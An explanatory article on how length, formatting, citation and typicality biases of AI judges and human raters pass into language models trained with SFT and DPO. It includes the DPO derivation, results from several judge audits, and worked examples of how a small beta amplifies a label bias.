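# How biases of AI judges and human raters pass into language models trained on their preference labels without reinforcement learning

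## Training on preference labels without reinforcement learning

A preference label is a judgment about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. It comes from a person, known as a rater, or from a language model acting as an AI judge. After its initial training, a language model can do little more than continue a text plausibly, and developers use large numbers of preference labels to turn it into an assistant whose answers people find useful. But raters and AI judges also favour things other than quality. They may prefer an answer because it is longer, has bullet points or sounds confident, and a model trained on many such labels may start to write that way.

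Researchers first studied this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train a second model to predict the preference labels and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Many developers instead train the language model directly on the labels, by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or direct preference optimization (DPO). What happens to the biases is less obvious with these methods.

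### From a prompt to a preference pair

A developer gives a model the prompt "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" and samples two answers. One is a single sentence with a number of days. The other gives the same number under a heading, with four bullet points and some advice on reheating. A rater picks the longer answer, and the developer stores the prompt with both answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. This record is called a preference pair. It doesn't include the rater's reason, which may have been that the reheating advice was useful or just that the bullet points looked thorough.

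A dataset contains many such pairs and stays fixed once training begins. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, used Anthropic's widely used Helpful and Harmless dataset in its experiments. That dataset has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a human label. The paper's outline of the method takes the responses from the model that will later be trained. In practice, other models often write the responses and an AI judge ranks them, according to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026). AI judges are used in large part because their labels are cheaper. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) puts the price of one human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of one from a strong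 AI judge at under a cent.

Learning from AI preference labels is usually called RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a term that Anthropic introduced in its work on Constitutional AI. In the strict sense, RLAIF keeps the RLHF procedure and changes only the source of the labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, and found performance comparable to that from human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the change as replacing a human's probability of preferring one answer with an AI's. This leaves open how closely the two probabilities match and how the mismatch affects the trained model. Comparable overall performance does not answer the second question, since two models can do equally well on average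 and differ in style.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses "RLAIF" more loosely, for any alignment whose main signal is AI-generated preferences. One of the two methods it develops is a variant of DPO, which involves no reinforcement learning. A result about "RLAIF" may therefore concern training with or without reinforcement learning.

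### Two ways to train on the pairs

SFT is the simpler option. The developer throws away the rejected answers and trains the model to reproduce the chosen ones word by word. The developer uses the labels only to select answers, and the model learns to copy everything about those answers, including features that played no part in the verdict. The gains can be small. When Rafailov and colleagues used this method for summaries of forum posts, the resulting model was not significantly better than the one they had started from.

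DPO uses both answers. It rests on an older statistical account of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. The answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the rewards differ by 1, and a 95% chance if they differ by 3. The word "reward" is slightly misleading, because $r$ is whatever quantity best accounts for the verdicts, whether or not it reflects quality. For example, if a label source favors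 bullet points, they raise an answer's reward.

RLHF estimates $r$ with a separate network, the reward model, and then adjusts the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The starting point is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after SFT. A setting called beta ($\beta$) fixes the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the fact that this trade-off has an exact solution:

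$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the probabilities. Write $\Delta_\pi(x,y)$ for the amount by which a model $\pi$ has raised an answer's log-probability above the reference model's:

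$$\Delta_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The reward is then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\Delta_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a verdict that contains nothing except the probabilities of two language models, and a developer can fit it to the pairs directly. This gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

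$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over its pairs. In each pair, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and $\Delta_\theta$ is that model's change in log-probability. The reference model stays frozen.

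Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, equal to beta times the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training. Both start at zero, so the formula initially gives the recorded verdict a probability of 50%. If beta is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. Their difference is 0.5, which raises the probability of the verdict to 62%. Pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

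The smaller beta is, the further the model has to move from the reference model to fit the same preference labels. If the labels favor one of two answers 73% of the time, they imply a reward difference of 1. To match it, the model must change the log-probabilities of the two answers by amounts that differ by 1 when beta is 1, and by 10 when beta is 0.1.

### What changes without the reinforcement learning

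In RLHF the model writes new answers throughout training, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This is in effect a search for text that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model learned from a limited set of pairs, it scores some texts highly for bad reasons, and a model trained against it for long enough tends to find them. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) treats the long-windedness of RLHF-trained models as a case of this, since the growth in length far exceeds the length difference between preferred and rejected answers in the data.

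DPO and SFT on chosen answers are both forms of offline preference training, meaning that the data is collected beforehand and no scorer judges new outputs. Training doesn't search for high-scoring text, so it can't reward a strange answer that the model happens to produce. One might reasonably expect this to be safer. Park and colleagues observed that reward exploitation is hard even to define without an explicit reward model, and that it was unclear whether the problem carried over to DPO. Rafailov and colleagues had earlier left the same question open, after noticing a slight drop in performance in one training run.

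That expectation covers only the damage caused by the search. DPO uses the same labels as RLHF and has the same objective, because it solves the RLHF trade-off directly. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, apart from shifts that affect all answers to a prompt equally. So if the reward behind the labels includes a bonus for bullet points, the optimum of the loss includes that bonus too. Training uses no fresh outputs from the model, but once it ends the model writes its own answers to new prompts, and no part of the training has checked how the learned preference extends to them.

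Some methods fall between reinforcement learning and training on a fixed set of preference labels. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes an online form of DPO, in which the current model generates new pairs of answers during training and a reward model estimates the probability that each answer wins. Because online DPO uses a reward model during training, its results are weak evidence about training on a fixed dataset.

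Offline DPO is still widely used, though it is no longer the automatic choice. Curci and colleagues say it survives because it costs less than training on a model's own outputs, works where no program can check the answer, and gives later reinforcement learning a better starting point than SFT alone. The open models Tülu 3 and *Olmo 3* (2025) were trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs. *EngGPT2* (2026) also follows SFT with a DPO-type stage and uses no separate reward model.

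Other recipes have moved away from DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning against an open reward model, which scores outputs from the model being trained rather than a fixed dataset. Lambert says the newest recipes rely on heavy reinforcement learning and on distillation from several specialised teacher models. He judges DPO to be "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on AI-labelled pairs.

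A later reinforcement learning stage may not undo what a model learned from DPO. According to Lambert, Tülu 3's final stage used only mathematics prompts. A program that checks the final number does not directly reward or penalize headings or tone.

### Random error and label bias

Random labelling errors average out as a dataset grows, but a consistent bias remains and can pass into the trained model. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, with one answer in each pair longer than the other. A tired rater who picks at random chooses the longer answer about 500 times, while an AI judge with a mild preference for length chooses it 600 times. With 100,000 pairs, the rater's share gets closer to 50%, while the judge's stays at 60%. In a Bradley-Terry model, the judge's choices correspond to a reward bonus of about 0.4 for the longer answer, and more data only makes the estimate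 of that bonus more precise.

Random error also weakens the training signal. If a source would prefer the better answer 90% of the time but one verdict in ten is flipped by accident, the recorded rate falls to 82%. The fitted reward difference shrinks, though it still favours the better answer. Label bias, a consistent tendency to favour a feature beyond what the feature adds to quality, instead shifts the fitted reward towards answers with that feature.

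Xia and colleagues define bias more broadly, as any gap between the AI judge's probability of preferring an answer and the human probability. Under that definition, the accidental flips would count as bias, because 82% differs from 90%. The definition also makes human preference the standard, so a preference for longer answers that the judge shares with raters does not count as bias. Curci and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing that a surface feature, such as length or formatting, should predict which answer was chosen no better than chance. But that test is too strict when the longer answer contains more useful content, and they acknowledge that such features can correlate with quality.

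Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels are "low-noise and high-bias". This is a practitioner's summary rather than a measurement, and there is some reason to doubt it, particularly the claim that human labels have low bias.

The DPO paper contains a small example of a judge that agreed well with people but was still biased. Rafailov and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 to compare summaries from their DPO model with summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning. People preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when the instructions asked only for the better summary, and 54% when they also asked which one was more concise. The researchers had added the second wording because GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did under the first. Under that first wording, GPT-4 agreed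 with individual human verdicts 70% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other (65%). The small gaps mean little with 272 respondents, but the agreement rate did not reveal GPT-4's bias towards longer, more repetitive summaries.

Mixing a small human-labelled set into a large AI-labelled one does not in general correct the bias either, as Xia and colleagues note. In the example above, adding 1,000 human labels split evenly between longer and shorter answers to the judge's 100,000 would lower the longer answer's share only from 60% to 59.9%.

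## What AI judges and human raters reward besides quality

AI judges can favour longer answers, react to the order of the answers, give too much weight to grammar or formatting, and score related models more highly, according to Google guidance described in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). This list doesn't show how strong each tendency is in a given judge or whether human raters share it.

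### Editing answers and modelling verdicts

One of the two main ways to measure label bias is to change a single surface feature of an answer, keep the content the same, and count how often the verdict changes. For example, an auditor might put a heading above a one-sentence answer about cooked rice and see whether the judge now prefers it. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues automated such edits for 12 kinds of bias.

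Measuring a judge's bias is difficult because the content of the answer has to stay fixed. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven AI judges score single answers from 1 to 10. For four of their seven bias types, they left the answer unchanged and only attached a remark, for example that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful. Any change in the score then comes from the remark, though a judge might reasonably treat such a remark as evidence. Lengthening an answer, however, means adding words, which usually carry information. Xu and colleagues therefore asked people to rate the lengthened or reworded answers, and found that the rated quality had not dropped.

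Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters to AI judges mainly because of this added information. They split an answer's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. In their controlled experiments, length affected verdicts through information mass. If they are right, a judge that picks the longer answer about rice may be rewarding the reheating advice, and whether this counts as bias depends on whether the user wanted that advice. Their correction, AdapAlpaca, compares answers only with others of similar length.

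The other method leaves the answers alone and looks for patterns in verdicts that already exist. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, used a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which measurable differences between answers A and B predict the winner:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \beta_1 d_{\text{length}} + \beta_2 d_{\text{citations}} + \dots + u$$

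Each $d$ is a difference between the two answers, and each $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO) is the weight that best fits the verdicts. The term $u$ accounts for other influences, such as which models wrote the answers and the type of question. This method works on natural answers and existing human labels. But features tend to occur together. A longer answer often has more headings and more facts, and it may come from a stronger model. The regression can separate the effect of length only from the effects of factors that the researchers measured. Hou and colleagues included an estimate of how much content is unique to each answer, but they still describe their results as correlations.

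### Length bias in GPT-4

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, were among the first to compare an AI judge's preference for longer answers with people's. They first had GPT-4 compare answers that one small model had written to three creative writing prompts, 100 answers per prompt. When the lengths differed a lot, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. They pointed out that this didn't establish a bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

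So they took human verdicts from the Helpful and Harmless dataset as the standard, and measured how much more often a judge disagreed with a person who had chosen the shorter answer:

$$P(\text{disagree} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{disagree} \mid \text{person chose longer})$$

One measure of length bias takes an AI judge's rate of disagreement with people when they preferred the shorter answer and subtracts its rate when they preferred the longer one. A positive score indicates a bias towards long answers, and a negative score a bias towards short ones. GPT-4 scored 0.328, a difference of about 33 percentage points, and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

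Saito and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 favours longer answers more than people do, but their metric supports this less firmly than it seems to, because a judge can score above zero while choosing the longer answer exactly as often as people do. Suppose that people and a judge each choose the longer answer 60% of the time, independently of each other. The judge then disagrees with 60% of the human choices of a shorter answer and 40% of the human choices of a longer one, and the difference gives a score of 0.2. The people in this dataset did tend to prefer longer answers, so some of GPT-4's score of 0.328 may come from ordinary disagreement.

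Even in 2023, the bias toward longer answers depended on the judge and the task. Saito and colleagues describe an earlier test in which researchers padded lists by repeating items. The padding fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10% of the time. In another study, GPT-4 gave higher scores to shorter summaries when it graded them one at a time.

### Five judges on equally good answers

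Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie and showed them to five models in 2025. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the answer with a given feature, such as greater length, minus the share in which it preferred the other answer. Scores range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no net preference. For a judge that never calls a tie, a length score of +0.44 means choosing the longer answer in 72% of pairs, and −0.12 means choosing it in 44%. In a Bradley-Terry model, these scores correspond to adding about 0.9 and −0.2 to the longer answer's reward.

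Formatting had the largest effect. Soumik showed the AI judges the same content in Markdown, with headings and bullet points, and as plain prose, and tried each pair in both orders. The scores in favour of Markdown were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. A score of 0.76 means that the judge chose the Markdown version 88 times out of 100, which is equivalent to a reward bonus of about 2.

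The judges may have been right to prefer Markdown, since formatting can make an answer easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges with the highest scores chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. This human sample was only two people, who agreed with each other on just 53% of the pairs, but the gap for the Gemini models is too large for that to explain. The preference also varied by subject. Claude chose Markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions, and showed no net preference in creative writing. GPT-4o's average was low, but it scored +0.40 on factual questions and −0.45 on creative writing.

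The judges' preferences on length differed in direction as well as strength. They compared 50 pairs of answers in which a model had expanded a short answer, from 64 words to 178 on average, without adding facts. Llama scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude −0.12. With only 50 pairs, chance could move a score by up to about 0.28 in either direction. The results therefore show a clear preference for length in Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a clear difference between those two and Claude, but they don't establish that Claude prefers short answers.

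All five judges preferred longer answers when the extra length added content. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and paired each with the original. The judges preferred the full version in 88% to 100% of cases. This fits Hu and colleagues' account. A regression without a measure of content would therefore find a length effect even in a judge that ignores padding.

Position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second, was at most 0.04 when Soumik showed the same answer twice, which makes a tie an easy verdict. Order matters more when the answers differ. On 400 ordinary pairs, GPT-4o called 4% ties, but this rose to 21% when Soumik ran each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped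 places. Position bias is less harmful for training than a bias towards Markdown. Position isn't a property of the answer, so if the developer randomizes the order, the bias adds random error to the labels but gives the model no style to copy.

### When one answer is better

In many preference pairs, one answer is clearly better, so a surface feature changes the label only if it outweighs the difference in quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this case, JudgeBiasBench, in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They started from pairs with human verdicts. To test features of style, they had a model rewrite both answers, weakening the feature in the better answer and adding it to the worse one. For length, this meant shortening the better answer and lengthening the worse one. They kept only the rewritten pairs on which a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with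 the human verdict. The benchmark covers 12 biases, including ones towards citations, flattery and a confident tone, with 291 to 500 pairs for each.

They measure the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. Starting from correct verdicts helps separate bias from plain error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made a mistake, but that doesn't show that it prefers any surface feature. The table gives the rates for seven of the 18 judges that Zhou and colleagues tested.

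| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | All biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8% | 61.9% | 38.5% |

A judge's overall robustness doesn't reliably predict how well it resists a particular bias. DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2 have nearly the same overall rate, but length misled o4-mini more than twice as often as Kimi K2. Fine-tuning a model to be a judge doesn't guarantee robustness either, since Auto-J was trained that way and did worse on length than any other model in the study. Zhou and colleagues also credit reasoning ability with reducing bias, but the evidence for that is weaker because Kimi K2 isn't a reasoning model and does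 about as well as those that are.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor measure of bias. Two reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B each matched about 83% of the original human verdicts, but the edits overturned 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

These rates partly reflect verdicts that changed just because the text did, rather than because of bias. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the edits turned 384 correct verdicts into wrong ones, but they also turned 291 wrong verdicts into correct ones, the opposite of what bias towards the added feature should cause. The corresponding numbers for GPT-3.5 were 1,087 and 118, a much clearer sign of bias. The filtering step may also make the rates too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did the checking, had strong preferences for length and Markdown in Soumik's tests, so the researchers will have discarded some pairs because the added feature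 swayed it.

The low rates in this benchmark are compatible with the high scores that Soumik found. A judge that slightly favors Markdown can prefer the Markdown answer in nearly every comparison between equally good answers, yet rarely prefer a bad answer to a good one because of its Markdown. The effect on a training set therefore depends on its pairs as well as on the judge, because a surface feature decides more labels when the two answers are closer in quality.

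### Starting from disagreements with people

The researchers in each of these audits chose in advance which features to test, so they could have missed some. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, instead derives its features from human preferences. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the team drew on 1,830 unanimous mismatches between human and model verdicts in five public datasets, then measured how often judges reversed a verdict when an answer's presentation changed. The average rates were 28.6% for recasting an answer as a comprehensive list, 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure.

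Two of these features, the focus on implementation and the narrative structure, match none of the 12 biases in JudgeBiasBench. They are also harder to call superficial, because an answer that focuses on how to carry something out may be more useful, and a "comprehensive" list may contain more than the original did.

GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts after the list rewrites and 36.6% after changes in length. In Soumik's tests, the same model had looked almost neutral on both formatting and length. The results may differ partly because a reversal rate counts changes in either direction, while opposite changes cancel out in Soumik's score. A judge that prefers lists for factual questions and prose for stories can average near zero and still reverse many verdicts. The preprint's rates may also be high because it drew on cases where judges and people had already disagreed.

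### Human raters are not a neutral baseline

Several of these audits use human verdicts as the standard, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict what people will choose, but those verdicts can still be biased. Hou and colleagues compared people with four AI judges on the same pairs of answers, all of which included citations, to scientific questions. One dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and the other, ResearchQA, supplied 169 by annotators with PhDs. They report each effect as the change in an answer's chance of winning when its lead over the other answer in some feature grows by one standard deviation.

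In SciArena, length had no clear effect on the researchers' choices (−1.2 percentage points, within the margin of error), while the AI judges Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers. In ResearchQA, extra length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points with the human annotators, but only by 11.2 with Gemma, 9.1 with Llama and 5.9 with Qwen. The fourth judge, Skywork-Critic, was trained specifically to compare answers and showed no significant length preference in either dataset.

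The 21.4-point figure is tentative because the sample is small and every ResearchQA pair compares an answer from GPT-4.1 mini with one from Gemini 2.5 Flash. If people preferred one model's answers for another reason, and that model also wrote longer answers, that preference could appear in the regression as an effect of length. Even so, the two datasets together rule out the simple explanation that length influences only AI judges.

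People and AI judges also responded differently to citations. In SciArena, people slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider variety of sources (+1.8 points) but had fewer citations overall (−3.5). All four AI judges favoured variety more strongly, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. Skywork-Critic penalized a higher number of citations by 12.8 points and Llama by 2.1, while the other two judges showed no clear effect. In ResearchQA, people marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list (−10.1 points), but the AI judges showed no comparable penalty.

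Unlike the human raters, the AI judges could not open the cited sources, so they could judge a citation only by its appearance. Hou and colleagues tested this by editing the reference lists in ResearchQA. Scrambling the words in titles or changing the publication years made all four judges 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose an answer. Future years, which are obviously impossible, had a smaller effect than wrong years in the past, which suggests that the judges were not checking the citations carefully.

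Other human raters also tend to favour surface features. The raters behind the Helpful and Harmless dataset tended to choose longer answers, and those behind another dataset, MultiPref, favoured both length and Markdown. This counts against Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels have low bias. A judge that reproduced the Helpful and Harmless labels perfectly would also tend to choose longer answers. Replacing AI labels with human ones may reduce a bias, increase it or introduce another.

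### The judge's instructions

A bias measurement applies to a particular combination of model and prompt. Soumik repeated the length test with two other prompts. One asked the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict. The other added a rubric to this, and Soumik ran each pair in both orders, counting conflicting verdicts as ties. Positive scores again mean a preference for the longer answer.

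| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, rubric and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the most elaborate prompt, all five judges favoured longer answers, and Claude's apparent preference for brevity disappeared. The rubric may contribute, since it includes marks for completeness and depth of reasoning, but prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step without the rubric had much the same effect. The same reasoning prompt lowered Claude's score for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, so a change that reduces one bias can increase another. With 50 pairs per judge, the individual shifts in length bias are uncertain.

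Hou and colleagues found their four judges fairly stable by comparison. At least 84% of verdicts stayed the same when they asked for step-by-step reasoning, and at least 97% when they added an instruction meant to counter length bias. But a judge's bias can change considerably even when most of its verdicts stay the same. GPT-4o's move from −0.04 to +0.26 requires only 15% of its verdicts to switch from the shorter answer to the longer one.

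To predict what a model will learn about length, developers therefore have to measure their particular judge's length preference, with the prompt they will use for labelling and on the kind of answers they will train on. The general rule that judges prefer longer answers is too simple for this, and a published figure for the same judge model under a different prompt may even show the opposite preference.

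## How the DPO loss turns a label bias into behaviour

Suppose a label source sees two versions of the same answer and picks the Markdown version 73% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this bias is worth one unit of reward. Even if the model started out using Markdown in 50% of its answers, the ideal solution to the DPO objective with a common setting of beta uses it in more than 99.9%, far above the 73% preference rate in the labels.

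### From a reward bonus to a multiplier

Suppose the label source acts on an answer's quality plus a fixed bonus $\theta$ for some feature. The reward behind the labels is then

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \theta f(y)$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer, and $f(y)$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. (This $\theta$ is a single number, unrelated to the model parameters in the DPO loss.) DPO has access only to the verdicts, so it fits $r$ as a whole. Putting this reward into the exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues started from gives

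$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{\,\theta f(y)/\beta}$$

Now take two versions of the same answer, $y^+$ with the feature and $y^-$ without it. They share a prompt and have the same quality, so dividing one probability by the other removes both $Z$ and $q$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \cdot e^{\,\theta/\beta}$$

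For any prompt, training on the biased labels makes the odds that an answer has the feature $e^{\theta/\beta}$ times what they would have been after ideal training on unbiased labels.

The table shows the ideal result for $\theta = 1$, assuming that the feature has no effect on quality.

| Beta | Odds multiplied by | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
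| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 99.6% |

A model that starts with the feature in 50% of its answers reproduces the label source's 73% only when beta is 1. In their experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. At 0.1, even a feature the model rarely used before training ends up in nearly every answer.

This happens because DPO shares RLHF's objective, which is reward minus a penalty for change. DPO treats the 73% as evidence that the feature is worth one unit of reward, so the optimal model uses the feature as often as the penalty allows. Going from 50% to 100% raises the average reward by 0.5. The penalty is beta times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is about 0.69 for this move. With a beta of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.07, far less than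 the reward gained. With a beta of 0.5, the penalty for the full move would be 0.35, and the last few percentage points would add more penalty than reward, so the optimum is 88%.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reached the same law in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* by asking what happens to minority opinions. If a share $p$ of raters prefers one of two answers, the ideal model raises the odds $p/(1-p)$ to the power $1/\beta$. An 80–20 split has odds of 4 to 1, which a beta of 0.1 turns into about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. They put typical values of beta between 0.01 and 0.1.

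The law also applies to biases that an audit could easily miss. If a judge picks the Markdown version 55% of the time, $\theta$ is only 0.2, but with a beta of 0.1 the ideal model goes from choosing Markdown 50% of the time to 88%.

DPO amplifies real differences in quality equally, so a feature with a bonus of 1 can outweigh any quality gap smaller than 1. But the model can often write the better answer and add the feature as well, in which case the bias changes its style without making its answers worse in other ways.

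### A bonus for typical text

The same algebra works for features that come in degrees. *Verbalized Sampling* examines a taste for typical text, meaning text that a language model finds probable. It adds a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to the reward, and the ideal solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, those that were already likely become more likely, and the rest become less likely. In HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness, 6,874 pairs of answers had the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, people gave higher helpfulness ratings to the more typical answer, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which language model measured typicality. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57 and a beta of 0.1, the exponent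 is 6.7, so an answer that was twice as likely as another would become about 100 times as likely as the other.

That last figure is only an illustration, because the estimate uses log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, so some of the estimated bias may be a reasonable preference for text that is easier to read.

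### What more labels can and cannot fix

Dividing by beta amplifies random error as well as bias. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs that differ only in Markdown, and the raters have no preference about it. Their votes will rarely split exactly evenly, so the fitted bonus will typically be off by about 0.06. With a beta of 0.1, an error of that size moves the ideal model from 50% to either 65% or 35%. With 100,000 pairs, the typical error falls to 0.006, and the ideal model stays within about two percentage points of 50%.

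A consistent bias doesn't shrink with more data. If a judge picks the Markdown answer 60% of the time, the ideal model uses Markdown 98% of the time, whether it learned from 1,000 pairs or 100,000.

Random flips in a biased judge's verdicts do little to reduce the effect of the bias either. If one verdict in ten is flipped, a judge that prefers Markdown 73% of the time still leads to an ideal Markdown rate above 99.9% when beta is 0.1.

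An experiment by Xia and colleagues shows how well DPO copes with random error in the labels. The task was to complete movie reviews positively. They flipped 40% of the labels, then restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. The DPO model's completion was more positive than the starting model's for 84% of prompts, compared with 96% when all the labels were correct. Xia and colleagues call the flipped labels biased, but the flips didn't favour any feature, so this resilience doesn't carry over to a judge that consistently favours length or Markdown.

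A small beta can help when rater errors are random. Slocum and colleagues compare its effect to a majority vote. If 63% of raters prefer the better answer and the rest choose the other by mistake, the model should give the better answer nearly every time. They note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the Helpful and Harmless dataset, and that much of this disagreement may be random. But the loss amplifies every majority preference in the same way, including one that comes from a shared bias.

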